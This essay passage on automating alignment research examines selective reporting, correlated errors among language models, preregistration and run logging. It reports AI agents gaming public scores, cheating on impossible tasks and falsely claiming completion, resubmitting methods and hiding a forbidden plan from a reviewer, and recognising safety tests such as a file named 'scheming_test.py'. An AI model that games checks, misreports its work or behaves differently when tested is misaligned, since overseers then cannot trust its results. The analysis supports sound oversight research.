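A user's prompt is the best documented of these, because researchers can change one sentence in it and compare the results. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) reports 1,326 runs with 13 coding agents whose users pressed them over several rounds to raise a publicly visible score. The pressure led some agents to raise the score in ways that defeated its purpose, although DeepSeek R1 and the Llama models rarely did. In one comparison, explicitly forbidding this exploitation cut its rate from 100% to 8.3%, while few employers could change their researchers' habits so easily.

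Developers can select results without influencing the agent. Suppose a company uses an agent with Sol's 16% false-positive rate to study 20 questions to which the true answer is "no effect". It can expect about three false positives. If it publishes those and deletes the rest, it has recreated the file-drawer problem, even if the agent reported every run honestly. The scoring step that Luo and colleagues examined automates this kind of selection.

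Training is an AI model's closest equivalent to a scientist's career. In reinforcement learning, a person or program scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more common. If clear findings score higher than inconclusive reports, the model will learn to produce clear findings, whether or not they are true. This can happen without any intention to deceive, just as no laboratory in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation decided to be careless. Every copy of a model has the same training and may make the same errors, so the effect could also be more uniform than in a human field, where some careful laboratories survive for a while.

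However, a training reward is easier to correct than a hiring incentive, because a hiring committee usually cannot know which of a candidate's findings are true. A developer can generate data with a known answer, as Liu did, and reward a model for reporting no effect when there is none. Developers may not do this consistently, since customers may also prefer an agent that finds something.

In these experiments, models given the same task behaved very differently. Sol made false claims in 16% of Liu's null samples and Terra in 44%, although both come from OpenAI. I think training is a likely reason, but the experiments do not show that it caused the agents' behaviour, because they all tested finished models. Nobody has tested this by training otherwise identical models with different rewards.

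### When the judges know the question

Experts might still catch poor work by agents. Suppose researchers gave agents the questions behind several unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to judge the answers. The agents could not look up the findings, and the authors could compare each answer with their own work.

Authors who have already worked on a question might be hard to persuade of any answer but their own, but they would be unusually well qualified to judge new work on it. Ordinary reviewers lack that experience, and four of them approved Bem's paper on precognition. An automated pipeline is meant to answer questions that nobody has answered yet, so it will rarely have reviewers with that experience.

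### From statistical tasks to alignment research

None of the experiments on search and selective reporting involved alignment research. Gunsilius and colleagues, Liu, and Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents statistical problems from economics, finance and social science. Luo and colleagues used an artificial machine-learning task, and *Chasing the Public Score* tested coding. The machine-learning studies are closest to alignment research, because an agent studying whether a model is honest would also have to choose test sets, measures and runs to report.

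But alignment research may favour a different kind of result. Psychologists and geneticists wanted to find effects, while a developer who hopes to release a system would like to find no misbehaviour. A weak test can produce that result without any manipulation. If a system misbehaves in 1% of situations, a test of 100 randomly chosen situations has a 37% chance of missing it. If an agent runs five such tests and reports only the most reassuring one, the chance that it reports no misbehaviour is 90%. A stricter significance threshold doesn't help, because it makes a finding of "no misbehaviour" easier to get.

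## Shared errors and missing feedback in automated alignment research

If an agent reports only the most reassuring of five tests, someone with its logs can find the other four. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned with errors that nobody would recognise even in a complete record. They focus on the case where no agent intends any harm, but researchers wrongly believe they have succeeded in aligning the next system. They set aside deliberate sabotage by agents, as well as the case where researchers find no way to align the next system and know they have failed.

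### Judgements that are hard to check

Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success, so that experts can reasonably disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Few people could write a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but almost anyone can check someone else's answer. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is consistently wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research depends on several of them.

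One such judgement is what a proxy measurement implies, such as whether a model that passes an honesty test would also be honest when much more was at stake. Another is how to combine many uncertain studies into one estimate of risk. Even routine work involves such judgements. An agent searching a model for misbehaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

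If developers train agents on human approval of their research, the agents will also learn the judges' mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues cite physicists' long belief in the aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, as evidence that scientific judgement is unreliable. The prediction markets on replications are more informative because their forecasts could be checked against the replication results. The traders were right about most findings but too optimistic overall.

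Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The developers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody has a known correct answer for checking whether a new system is safe.

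### Five reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make mistakes that reviewers miss, so Bowkis and colleagues need reasons to expect worse from agents. They give five.

The first is optimisation pressure, because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's papers contain 100 errors. Reviewers can spot 80 of them, and training removes nine in ten of those 80, leaving eight visible errors and 20 hidden ones. The papers are better, but reviewers now find only eight errors and may conclude that hardly any are left. Bowkis and colleagues add that further training could make the remaining errors even harder to see.

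Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers would not think to look for them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent saves a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) in a file called "scheming_test.py". A model that can read the file name may realise it is being tested and change its behaviour.

Third, research by agents may be more correlated. Copies of one model share their training data and their weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so they may all make the same error. Fourth, agents can produce far more research than people can, which means more errors in total, more pressure on reviewers to read quickly, and more hidden connections between studies. Finally, the solution for a very advanced system might rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

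The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Several teams have measured correlated errors between models, but arguments beyond human understanding are still a prediction about future systems. Reviewers of human research were already overloaded and missed many errors, so agents could make review worse without making new kinds of mistakes. Errors could also accumulate if agents design the measures that other agents try to improve, because a flaw in one measure would affect every study that used it.

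### Ten studies that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest a new agent is safe but all rely on the same theory of how such agents behave. To see how much this shared theory can matter, suppose each study has a 0.9 chance of a reassuring result if the system is safe and a 0.3 chance if it is not. One reassuring result then favours "safe" by 3 to 1. If all ten results are reassuring and the studies are independent, together they favour "safe" by 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1.

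Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is wrong, and that every study then gives a reassuring result whether or not the system is safe. For example, the system might recognise all the tests and behave well in them. The odds become

(0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 0.414 / 0.100 ≈ 4 to 1

Someone who initially thought the system was as likely to be safe as unsafe would now put the chance that it is unsafe at about 19%, instead of one in 59,000. This can happen even if no study contains a mistake in its data or analysis.

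More studies with the same assumption do not solve the problem. In this example, the odds peak at 6.4 to 1 after four reassuring results, then fall to about 2 to 1 after 20. Sound tests should occasionally fail even a safe system, so a long unbroken run of passes suggests that something is wrong with the tests.

Spreading the studies over separate assumptions helps much more. In the table, each assumption still has a 10% chance of failing, and failures are treated as independent.

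| What the ten reassuring studies rely on | Odds in favour of "safe" |
|---|---|
| One assumption behind all ten | About 4 to 1 |
| Two assumptions, with five studies each | About 38 to 1 |
| Five assumptions, with two studies each | About 2,000 to 1 |
| No assumption that could fail | 59,049 to 1 |

Human science has often had some of this separation, because rival groups used different methods and wanted different answers. Geneticists who doubted the candidate-gene studies of depression could test them with other people's data and a method that did not depend on choosing the right gene. Supporters and sceptics of the facial feedback hypothesis designed the 2022 experiment together. The researchers who reanalysed SCORE's data sets often got different results, which means that they did not all make the same analytical choices.

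Human researchers were never fully independent of one another. Many gene-by-environment studies reused the same samples, and laboratories that used the same misidentified cell line made the same error. But the researchers had at least trained in different places and argued with one another, whereas an automated pipeline might assign the experiments, the reviews and the summary to copies of one model.

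Readers may distrust agents' research and discount it, which would make overconfidence less likely but waste much of the good work. They would have to discount the whole body of evidence, not just each paper. If a reader counted each of the ten studies as only 2 to 1 evidence, multiplying them would still give her odds of 1,024 to 1. She may also be unable to tell which studies belong together. Bowkis and colleagues note that dependencies can exist among groups of papers even when no two of them are correlated, and that new ones can appear suddenly. If the next agent learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become invalid at the same time.

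### How often language models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies may not give independent opinions, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

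The 33% baseline is too low for measuring independence, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Shared wrong answers affect a vote the same way whatever their cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

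Statisticians can convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then

effective number of judges = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of models would be equivalent to more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

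Kohli estimated an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators. The comparison favours people because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. It also treats the annotators as interchangeable, which may hide blind spots shared by particular people.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on 400 pairs of answers, each with a known better answer. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were less accurate than the leading commercial ones, but their errors were more independent.

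| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six commercial and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three rival companies, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Adding weaker open-weight models to the commercial ones doubled the effective number of judges, but the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than those three models alone. A developer may therefore have to choose between the most accurate panel and the one whose agreement provides the most independent evidence.

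All these tests used short questions with agreed answers. Models' judgements about whether an experiment supports a safety claim could be more or less correlated than their answers here. Still, the results are reason enough not to treat agreement between different companies' models as independent confirmation without first measuring the correlation.

### When models judge each other's work

Shared errors also affect review, because a judge that would have made the same mistake will miss it. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, and underrated more accurate ones because they could not identify correct answers to questions they would have got wrong. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges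 gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

A second review by a related model may therefore add little. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second model from the same family audited a judge's biased verdicts and recovered only a fraction of the lost accuracy. But a judge may prefer a related model's answers because they really are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses attempts to separate this from bias.

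The same difficulty arises with whole papers. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference in which AI reviewers scored 100 human-written papers on machine learning and AI-written papers on the same topics. The AI-written paper scored higher in 66% of comparisons and the human-written one in 26%. Human reviewers did not share this preference. To save time, the agent that wrote the papers predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, so the AI reviewers often preferred invented results to real ones. They also gave persistently low scores to some human papers that discussed risks or fairness, which would be a serious fault in reviewers of alignment research.

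Data from real conferences do not show the same favouritism. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairings of papers and reviews. Reviewers who used AI scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The apparent extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers disappeared when Sharma and colleagues controlled for quality. Reviewers who used AI were lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. Reviews written entirely by AI gave all papers such similar scores that they failed to separate good papers from bad ones.

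Both results could be right, because the simulation used papers written entirely by an agent, while most real authors had used AI for only some of the text. Either way, a pipeline that relied on such reviewers would accept too much weak work.

### Feedback that could come too late

In other fields, something outside the original research eventually exposed the errors. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent for a claim that an AI system is safe.

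| False conclusion | What exposed it | How long it took | Nearest check on an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words about old age make people walk slowly | A repeat with automatic timing | 16 years | Rerun the experiment |
| A serotonin gene makes people vulnerable to stress | Data on several hundred thousand people | 16 years | Test many more situations |
| Signing at the top of a form makes people honest | Failed repeats, then the raw data | 8 to 9 years | Rerun the tests and inspect the agents' data and logs |
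| Suppressing extra heartbeats saves lives | A trial that counted deaths | About two years from the start of the trial | Deploy the system and see whether it does serious harm |

Alignment researchers could do the first three checks much faster than psychologists or geneticists did, because they do not have to recruit participants and can run the same test thousands of times. But these checks only establish whether a system really behaves well in the tests. The heart drugs also did well on the measure that doctors used, and researchers discovered that the measure was misleading only by counting deaths.

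A developer cannot safely run that last check on a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The organisers of the heart trial could stop giving patients the drugs, but people might not be able to stop a system that was working against them. If the developer acts on a false safety assessment, the system will also help to assess its successor, so the error could spread to the next assessment before anyone finds it.

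This matters more if serious failures would come without warning. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write out their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. If more capable systems also have small, visible failures first, developers can correct their methods as they go, much as doctors do. But Bowkis and colleagues doubt that methods tested on weaker systems will keep working on systems more capable than people. They also note that experts disagree about how dangerous such a system would be if it were misaligned.

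### Research that experiments or proofs can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about at least some kinds of research. The easiest kind to evaluate is research where the main question is whether a score has improved. What he calls normal science is harder to evaluate, but people can check its claims with experiments or proofs. The hardest kind is conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, where people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right.

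Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, so agents could do much of it under supervision. Some of this work would help with the harder research, for instance by testing ways to supervise agents or studying whether a model that behaves well on checkable tasks also behaves well on other tasks. He still considers failure plausible because agents might scheme or developers might not allow enough time.

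The replication record gives reasons to be less confident. Carlsmith counts biology and neuroscience as normal science, but fewer than half of the positive results in the cancer biology project replicated, and neuroscience studies typically had low statistical power. Researchers may not check a claim even when an experiment could test it. His argument is stronger for experiments on AI models, because repeating one can take hours instead of years.

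The best evidence for his view so far comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and sharing the results.

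People had fixed the tests in advance. Each fault had three to five public benchmarks, and a method had to do well on all of them to score highly. A separate program did the scoring and rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the benchmarks' test questions, and did not know that Chen and colleagues had held back another benchmark to test whether the improvements generalized.

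For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. They reduced the fault in almost all the automated audits, which used simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. These results are far better evidence than a good score on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve.

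The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers, who proposed methods for seven of the faults. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

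In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. But the agent had chosen its methods by their scores on the same audit, so the 65% is less convincing than the results on the hidden benchmarks.

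### What the August tests leave unmeasured

Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers already knew how to measure. An agent cannot improve a score for a fault that nobody has noticed, or one so rare that the tests never trigger it. Some faults may appear only when a system works on a task for days, which makes each attempt slow and expensive. The study also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, or whether the methods had damaged abilities outside the three it measured.

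People chose the faults and benchmarks in advance, and a program determined which methods worked, so the agents never had to decide whether a model was safe. Chen and colleagues chose this kind of problem partly because it avoids the judgements that concern Bowkis and colleagues, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Their success therefore does little to weaken the argument about overall safety assessments.

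The study also contains some evidence that the agents' research was correlated. Although each agent could choose its own approach, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power-seeking used the same general family of training techniques. The agents had all read the same survey of the literature and could see each other's results, so they may have sensibly copied what worked. But if the common approach had a flaw that the benchmarks missed, most of the methods would share it.

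Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, much as a psychologist might repeat a small study until it worked. Other agents imitated the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The study reported no methods from the cheating attempts. But Claude Opus 4.8, the model that powered the agents, also approved their code and confirmed the suspected cheating. It could have missed whatever the agents did not recognise as cheating, so the true rate may be higher.

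## Safeguards from human science and their use in AI pipelines

Chen and colleagues could count the agents' cheating because they had a record of all 1,601 attempts. Journals have never had such a record for the studies they publish, so in this respect an automated pipeline could be easier to police than a human field. Other safeguards, most clearly preregistration, become weaker when agents do the research.

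### Registering the plan in advance

Heart research provides striking evidence that preregistration limits flexible analysis. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published later. Investigators had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

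Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without a declared main outcome, researchers might have presented these 12 as successes, and the later trials would have looked much like the earlier ones.

Still, this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that investigators used placebos about as often in both periods, so tougher comparisons are unlikely to explain the drop. A change in what the trials measured doesn't explain it either. About half of the earlier trials had a main outcome such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the later ones. But among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, roughly seven of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and one of 21 did afterwards. It is harder to rule out that new heart drugs were getting less effective,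 or that ordinary care had improved so much that a new drug could add little. Some of the later trials had also begun in the early 1990s, before the site existed, so their investigators can't have registered them there beforehand.

Registration does little if researchers ignore the plan and nobody checks. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a review of earlier studies, found that a median of 31% of trials published a different main outcome from the one registered. Later samples were similar, with 33% of 389 trials in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* and 27% of 285 in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*. These changes are not all innocent corrections, since *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that changing the main outcome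 after a trial had ended was associated with a significant result. Many investigators also register late. Taylor and Gorman (2022), in *Registration and primary outcome reporting in behavioral health trials*, cite studies in which one-third to two-thirds of registered trials had already started when they were registered.

Psychologists did no better at first. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science* against their plans. Two followed their plans completely. The authors disclosed every departure in one other study and none in nine.

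Even prominent reformers have wrongly described their work as preregistered. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024) reported that 86% of the team's attempts to replicate new findings had succeeded, and credited practices such as preregistration and large samples. The team included Brian Nosek, who had coordinated the 2015 psychology project, and Leif Nelson, who had helped to show how flexible analysis produces false positives. *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (Bak-Coleman and Devezer, 2024) pointed out that the team had originally planned to test whether effects shrink merely because scientists study them. The team found no such decline and moved most of that result to the supplement. It had not preregistered its measures of replicability, although the paper said it had.

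*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, describes reviewing it for the journal's investigation. She could not work out whether the "original discoveries" were the pilot studies or the later confirmatory ones, and found registrations for only a handful of the pilots. Another writer commented on her post that many papers with the same faults are never retracted. The study had no comparison group of laboratories working in the old way, so it could not have shown that preregistration works, though its retraction doesn't show that preregistration fails.

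Reviewers had warned the authors about the missing details of the pilots before publication, but reviewers often don't look at the preregistered plan. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, cites an analysis of 201 articles in the PLOS journals, in which at least one reviewer mentioned opening the preregistration for only 14% of the articles. An AI reviewer could easily compare every paper with its plan, and this is one of the better uses of AI review.

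### Why an agent can analyse first and register later

Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet. If a psychologist registers a plan in March and recruits participants in April, she cannot have tried her analysis on their data beforehand. But an AI agent with an existing data set can run 100 analyses, pick one, and then register a plan that predicts its result. The timestamp would be genuine, but it would show only that the plan came before the official run.

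The same problem arises when researchers use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify thousands of texts. They can adjust the prompt until the model gives the answer they want. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering the study for a model that does not exist yet. Researchers develop their prompts and settings on current models, register them with a list of eligible future models, and run the analysis on the first eligible model released after registration.

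Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. The first was what share of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The second was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which should be about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and looked for answers at least three percentage points too high. They could follow up 23 such false results for the reviews and 44 for the food diaries. With the next model, the same prompt and settings no longer gave a false result in 17 of the 23 cases and 32 of the 44. In the part of the study the team had preregistered, the false result disappeared in six of seven cases.

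In the food-diary task, about 24% of all usable combinations gave a false result, and 27% of those that gave one did so again with the next model. Registration therefore removed the advantage of searching, but not the ordinary errors, which were common because the threshold was lenient. The team used a threshold of 53%, but with 100 diaries the share would have to reach 59% to be significant at the 5% level. In the review task, 26% of the false results carried over, compared with a rate of 12% among all combinations, so some misleading prompts worked on more than one model.

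A researcher registering on a random day during the study would have waited a median of only ten days for the next model. But a safety assessment concerns one particular system, and testing its successor would not establish whether that system is safe. A developer could instead commit to the tests, the number of runs and the definition of failure before the new system exists, so that nobody could tune the tests to let it pass. This protection would weaken if the developer saw the results, retrained the system and ran the same tests again.

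Hullman objects to making preregistration a general requirement. A p-value can be valid without it if the calculation accounts for every choice that depended on the data. She also fears that a strict rule would penalise exploratory research, which has produced much of the progress in machine learning. For agents, both points are reasons to keep a full record of the search rather than forbid it.

### Recording every run

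The software that runs the agents can automatically save every attempt, including those that would otherwise be left in the file drawer. The record would have to include runs that crashed or that someone stopped early, along with the data, code, prompts, random seeds and exact model version for every run. It should also show which results the agent had already seen when it decided what to report. Saving the instructions without the output is not enough. *Research-grade AI* (Weech, 2026) points out that a company can withdraw a commercial model and that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The log must not be editable by the agent or by anyone who benefits from a favourable result.

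With a complete log, a reader can count the tests behind each finding. Suppose an agent runs 400 tests and reports only the 40 that are significant. A reader who sees just those 40 can only guess what share of them are false positives. If she knows about all 400, she can calculate that the discovery rate is 10%. Sorić's formula then gives a maximum false-discovery rate of 47%, provided each test really has a 5% error rate. She can also demand a stricter significance threshold, as geneticists do when they test a million variants.

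Registries in human science show why someone has to check whether preregistered results are published. Weech reports that eight to nine years after economists had preregistered more than 5,000 hypotheses, her team could trace only 42% of them to public results. The registry made it possible to see which results were missing, but did not get them published. In a randomised trial, a standard reporting template helped researchers publish more of their results, so part of the problem may be the work that reporting takes.

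A program can count runs and check that none are missing, but it takes judgement to decide whether an agent discarded a run because of a real bug or because the result was unwelcome. The person making that decision should not depend on the agent's summary. There will also be far too many runs to read them all. Hullman cites a model by Fishman and Sekeres in which economists would need about 7,000 robustness checks per paper, instead of the usual 50, to make up for how easy AI has made analysis. A sensible reader would closely study a random sample of runs, along with every run behind the main conclusions. Luo and colleagues' experiments showed that logs make faults easier to find, but a language model that had them still made many mistakes.

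### When the same model repeats a study

Agents could also make studies much easier to repeat. The simplest task is reproduction, which means checking whether a paper's data and code produce the published numbers. Weech hopes for a "push-button" tool that would do this, and several organisations are working on one.

Reaching a published result without the original code is much harder. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) gave agents data and a research question, mostly from published papers, without saying which analysis to use. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached the same conclusion as the reference analysis, with a similar p-value, in 65% of attempts at the easier tasks and 31% at the harder ones. If such an agent fails to reach a paper's result, the mistake may well be the agent's.

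A successful replication can also be misleading, especially if it repeats the original study's mistakes. Suppose agents test 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and in one study in ten the agent makes a mistake that produces a positive result whether or not the hypothesis is true. About 61% of the positive results will be false. If another agent with unrelated mistakes repeats those studies on new data, 22% of the results that are positive both times will be false. If the same model repeats them and makes the same mistakes, the figure is 58%, because the second round removes most of the false positives caused by chance but none of those caused by the mistakes.

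In Hullman's examples from machine learning, a new method may beat its rivals every time because test data leaked into its training or because the researchers tuned the rivals badly. Repeating the experiment would make either result look more solid. A better check would use different test data, and different code written by someone who had not seen the original. Switching to another company's model helps less than one might expect, because leading models make many of the same errors.

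### Tests with known answers

A more direct way to find out how often agents are wrong is to give them problems with known answers. The data might contain no effect, a real effect of known size, or a planted fault such as a few absurd values. Few human researchers would have sat through hundreds of such tests, but an agent can take them every time its developer changes the model.

Both the false positive rate and the rate of missed effects matter, because an agent can avoid false positives by never finding anything. Liu's 5% rule nearly eliminated false positives, but it also made the agents miss many more real effects. The number of tests matters too, since an agent with no false positives in 100 null data sets could still have an actual false positive rate of almost 3%.

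Miao and colleagues built a set of 425 such problems from economics, biology and medicine, and used other problems to train an agent. In one example, the question was whether tumours with more mutations also contained a higher proportion of cancer cells. A few extreme values made the two seem strongly related. GPT-5.4 identified the extreme values but still ran an ordinary regression and reported a relation. A rank-based test, which extreme values hardly affect, found no relation.

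The agent, Fisher-R1, started as a small open-weight model. It was first trained on 3,851 analyses in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached the right conclusion. It was then trained on simulated data, with a program rewarding it mainly for getting close to the correct p-value. Some of the simulated data contained no effect, so the agent could also earn the full reward for correctly reporting no effect. The table gives the average success rate for a single attempt.

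| Agent | Right conclusion, easier tasks | Right conclusion, harder tasks | Conclusion and p-value both right, easier tasks | Conclusion and p-value both right, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 14B model | 79% | 52% | 41% | 24% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87% | 66% | 64% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 58% | 65% | 31% |

Training on known answers clearly helped, and a small model caught up with a much larger commercial one. But the conclusion is a choice between two options, so getting 66% right on the harder tasks is not impressive. Much of the improvement came from completing more tasks. In a smaller version of Fisher-R1, the share of tasks that failed for practical reasons fell from 44% to 9%, while errors in choosing a method fell only from 12% to 7%. On tasks with planted faults in the data, its success rate rose from 12% to 23%.

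The answer key treats the original experts' analysis as correct, but SCORE's reanalysts often got different effect sizes from the same data, so an agent could lose marks for a defensible choice. Miao and colleagues also tested one hypothesis at a time, so an agent that did well could still run 100 analyses on its next project and report the best one. Liu's null samples come closer to testing for that, since his agents could try many models before deciding whether there was an effect.

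### Predicting which findings will replicate

Some researchers have tried to judge published findings without repeating the studies. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, describes machine-learning models that Yang, Youyou and Uzzi trained on the text and statistics of 96 papers from the 2015 psychology project. The models then predicted the results of 317 other replications and were right 65% to 78% of the time.

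Lee compares this with 0.52 for prediction markets and 0.48 for surveys, but those figures look like correlations rather than shares of correct forecasts. In the four projects that Gordon and colleagues pooled, markets and surveys were both right about as often as these models. The two sets of studies differ, but there is no clear sign that the models did better than people.

Lee objects mainly to what the models are trained to predict. In their training data, a finding counted as replicated if the replication team judged that it had been, which was true of 39% of the studies. When researchers pooled the original and new data, 68% of the effects were statistically significant. A model trained on the first definition may be a poor guide to how much confidence the combined evidence deserves.

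Yang's group later trained a model on 388 papers and applied it to more than 14,000. According to *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*, a blog post by some of the critics, many of the 14,000 came from journals and subfields very different from those in the training set. Another team found that the model relied on writing style. If funders or journals used such scores, authors could raise them by changing their wording without improving the research.

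Agents would make this worse, because a developer could train them to maximize the score. They would learn to write papers that looked replicable, and readers could no longer learn anything from the score. Even without such training, the score would be a weak filter. If half of all findings replicate and the model is right 70% of the time in both directions, three in ten of the papers it passes will fail to replicate. I think such predictions are useful mainly for deciding what to retest first, since a wrong guess then leads to only one unnecessary replication.

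### The fault that none of these fixes

Researchers have tested remedies for some of these faults. Large samples and strict thresholds made genetics far more reliable, and registered reports contain far fewer positive results than standard articles. Known-answer tests can measure an agent's false positives, and training on them can improve its analyses. Complete logs are promising, but experiments have measured only whether they help a reader spot faults, not whether they lead to fewer false findings. Errors that several models share have no comparable remedy, beyond checks that rest on different assumptions.

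None of these safeguards corrects a poor proxy. SANDS, one of the two successful heart trials after 2000, found a significant benefit on its registered main outcome, the thickness of an artery wall in the neck. But Kaplan and Irvin note that the treatment did not reduce heart attacks and similar events, and that patients who received it had more adverse effects. The trial's authors doubted that these patients would be better off in the long run.

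Doctors could find this out because they could also count the heart attacks. An alignment researcher might do something similar on a small scale by training a model to misbehave in a particular way and checking whether the agents' honesty tests detect it. This would expose a test that misses a known fault, but it would not show whether the test can detect a fault nobody has thought of in a system more capable than any people have studied.
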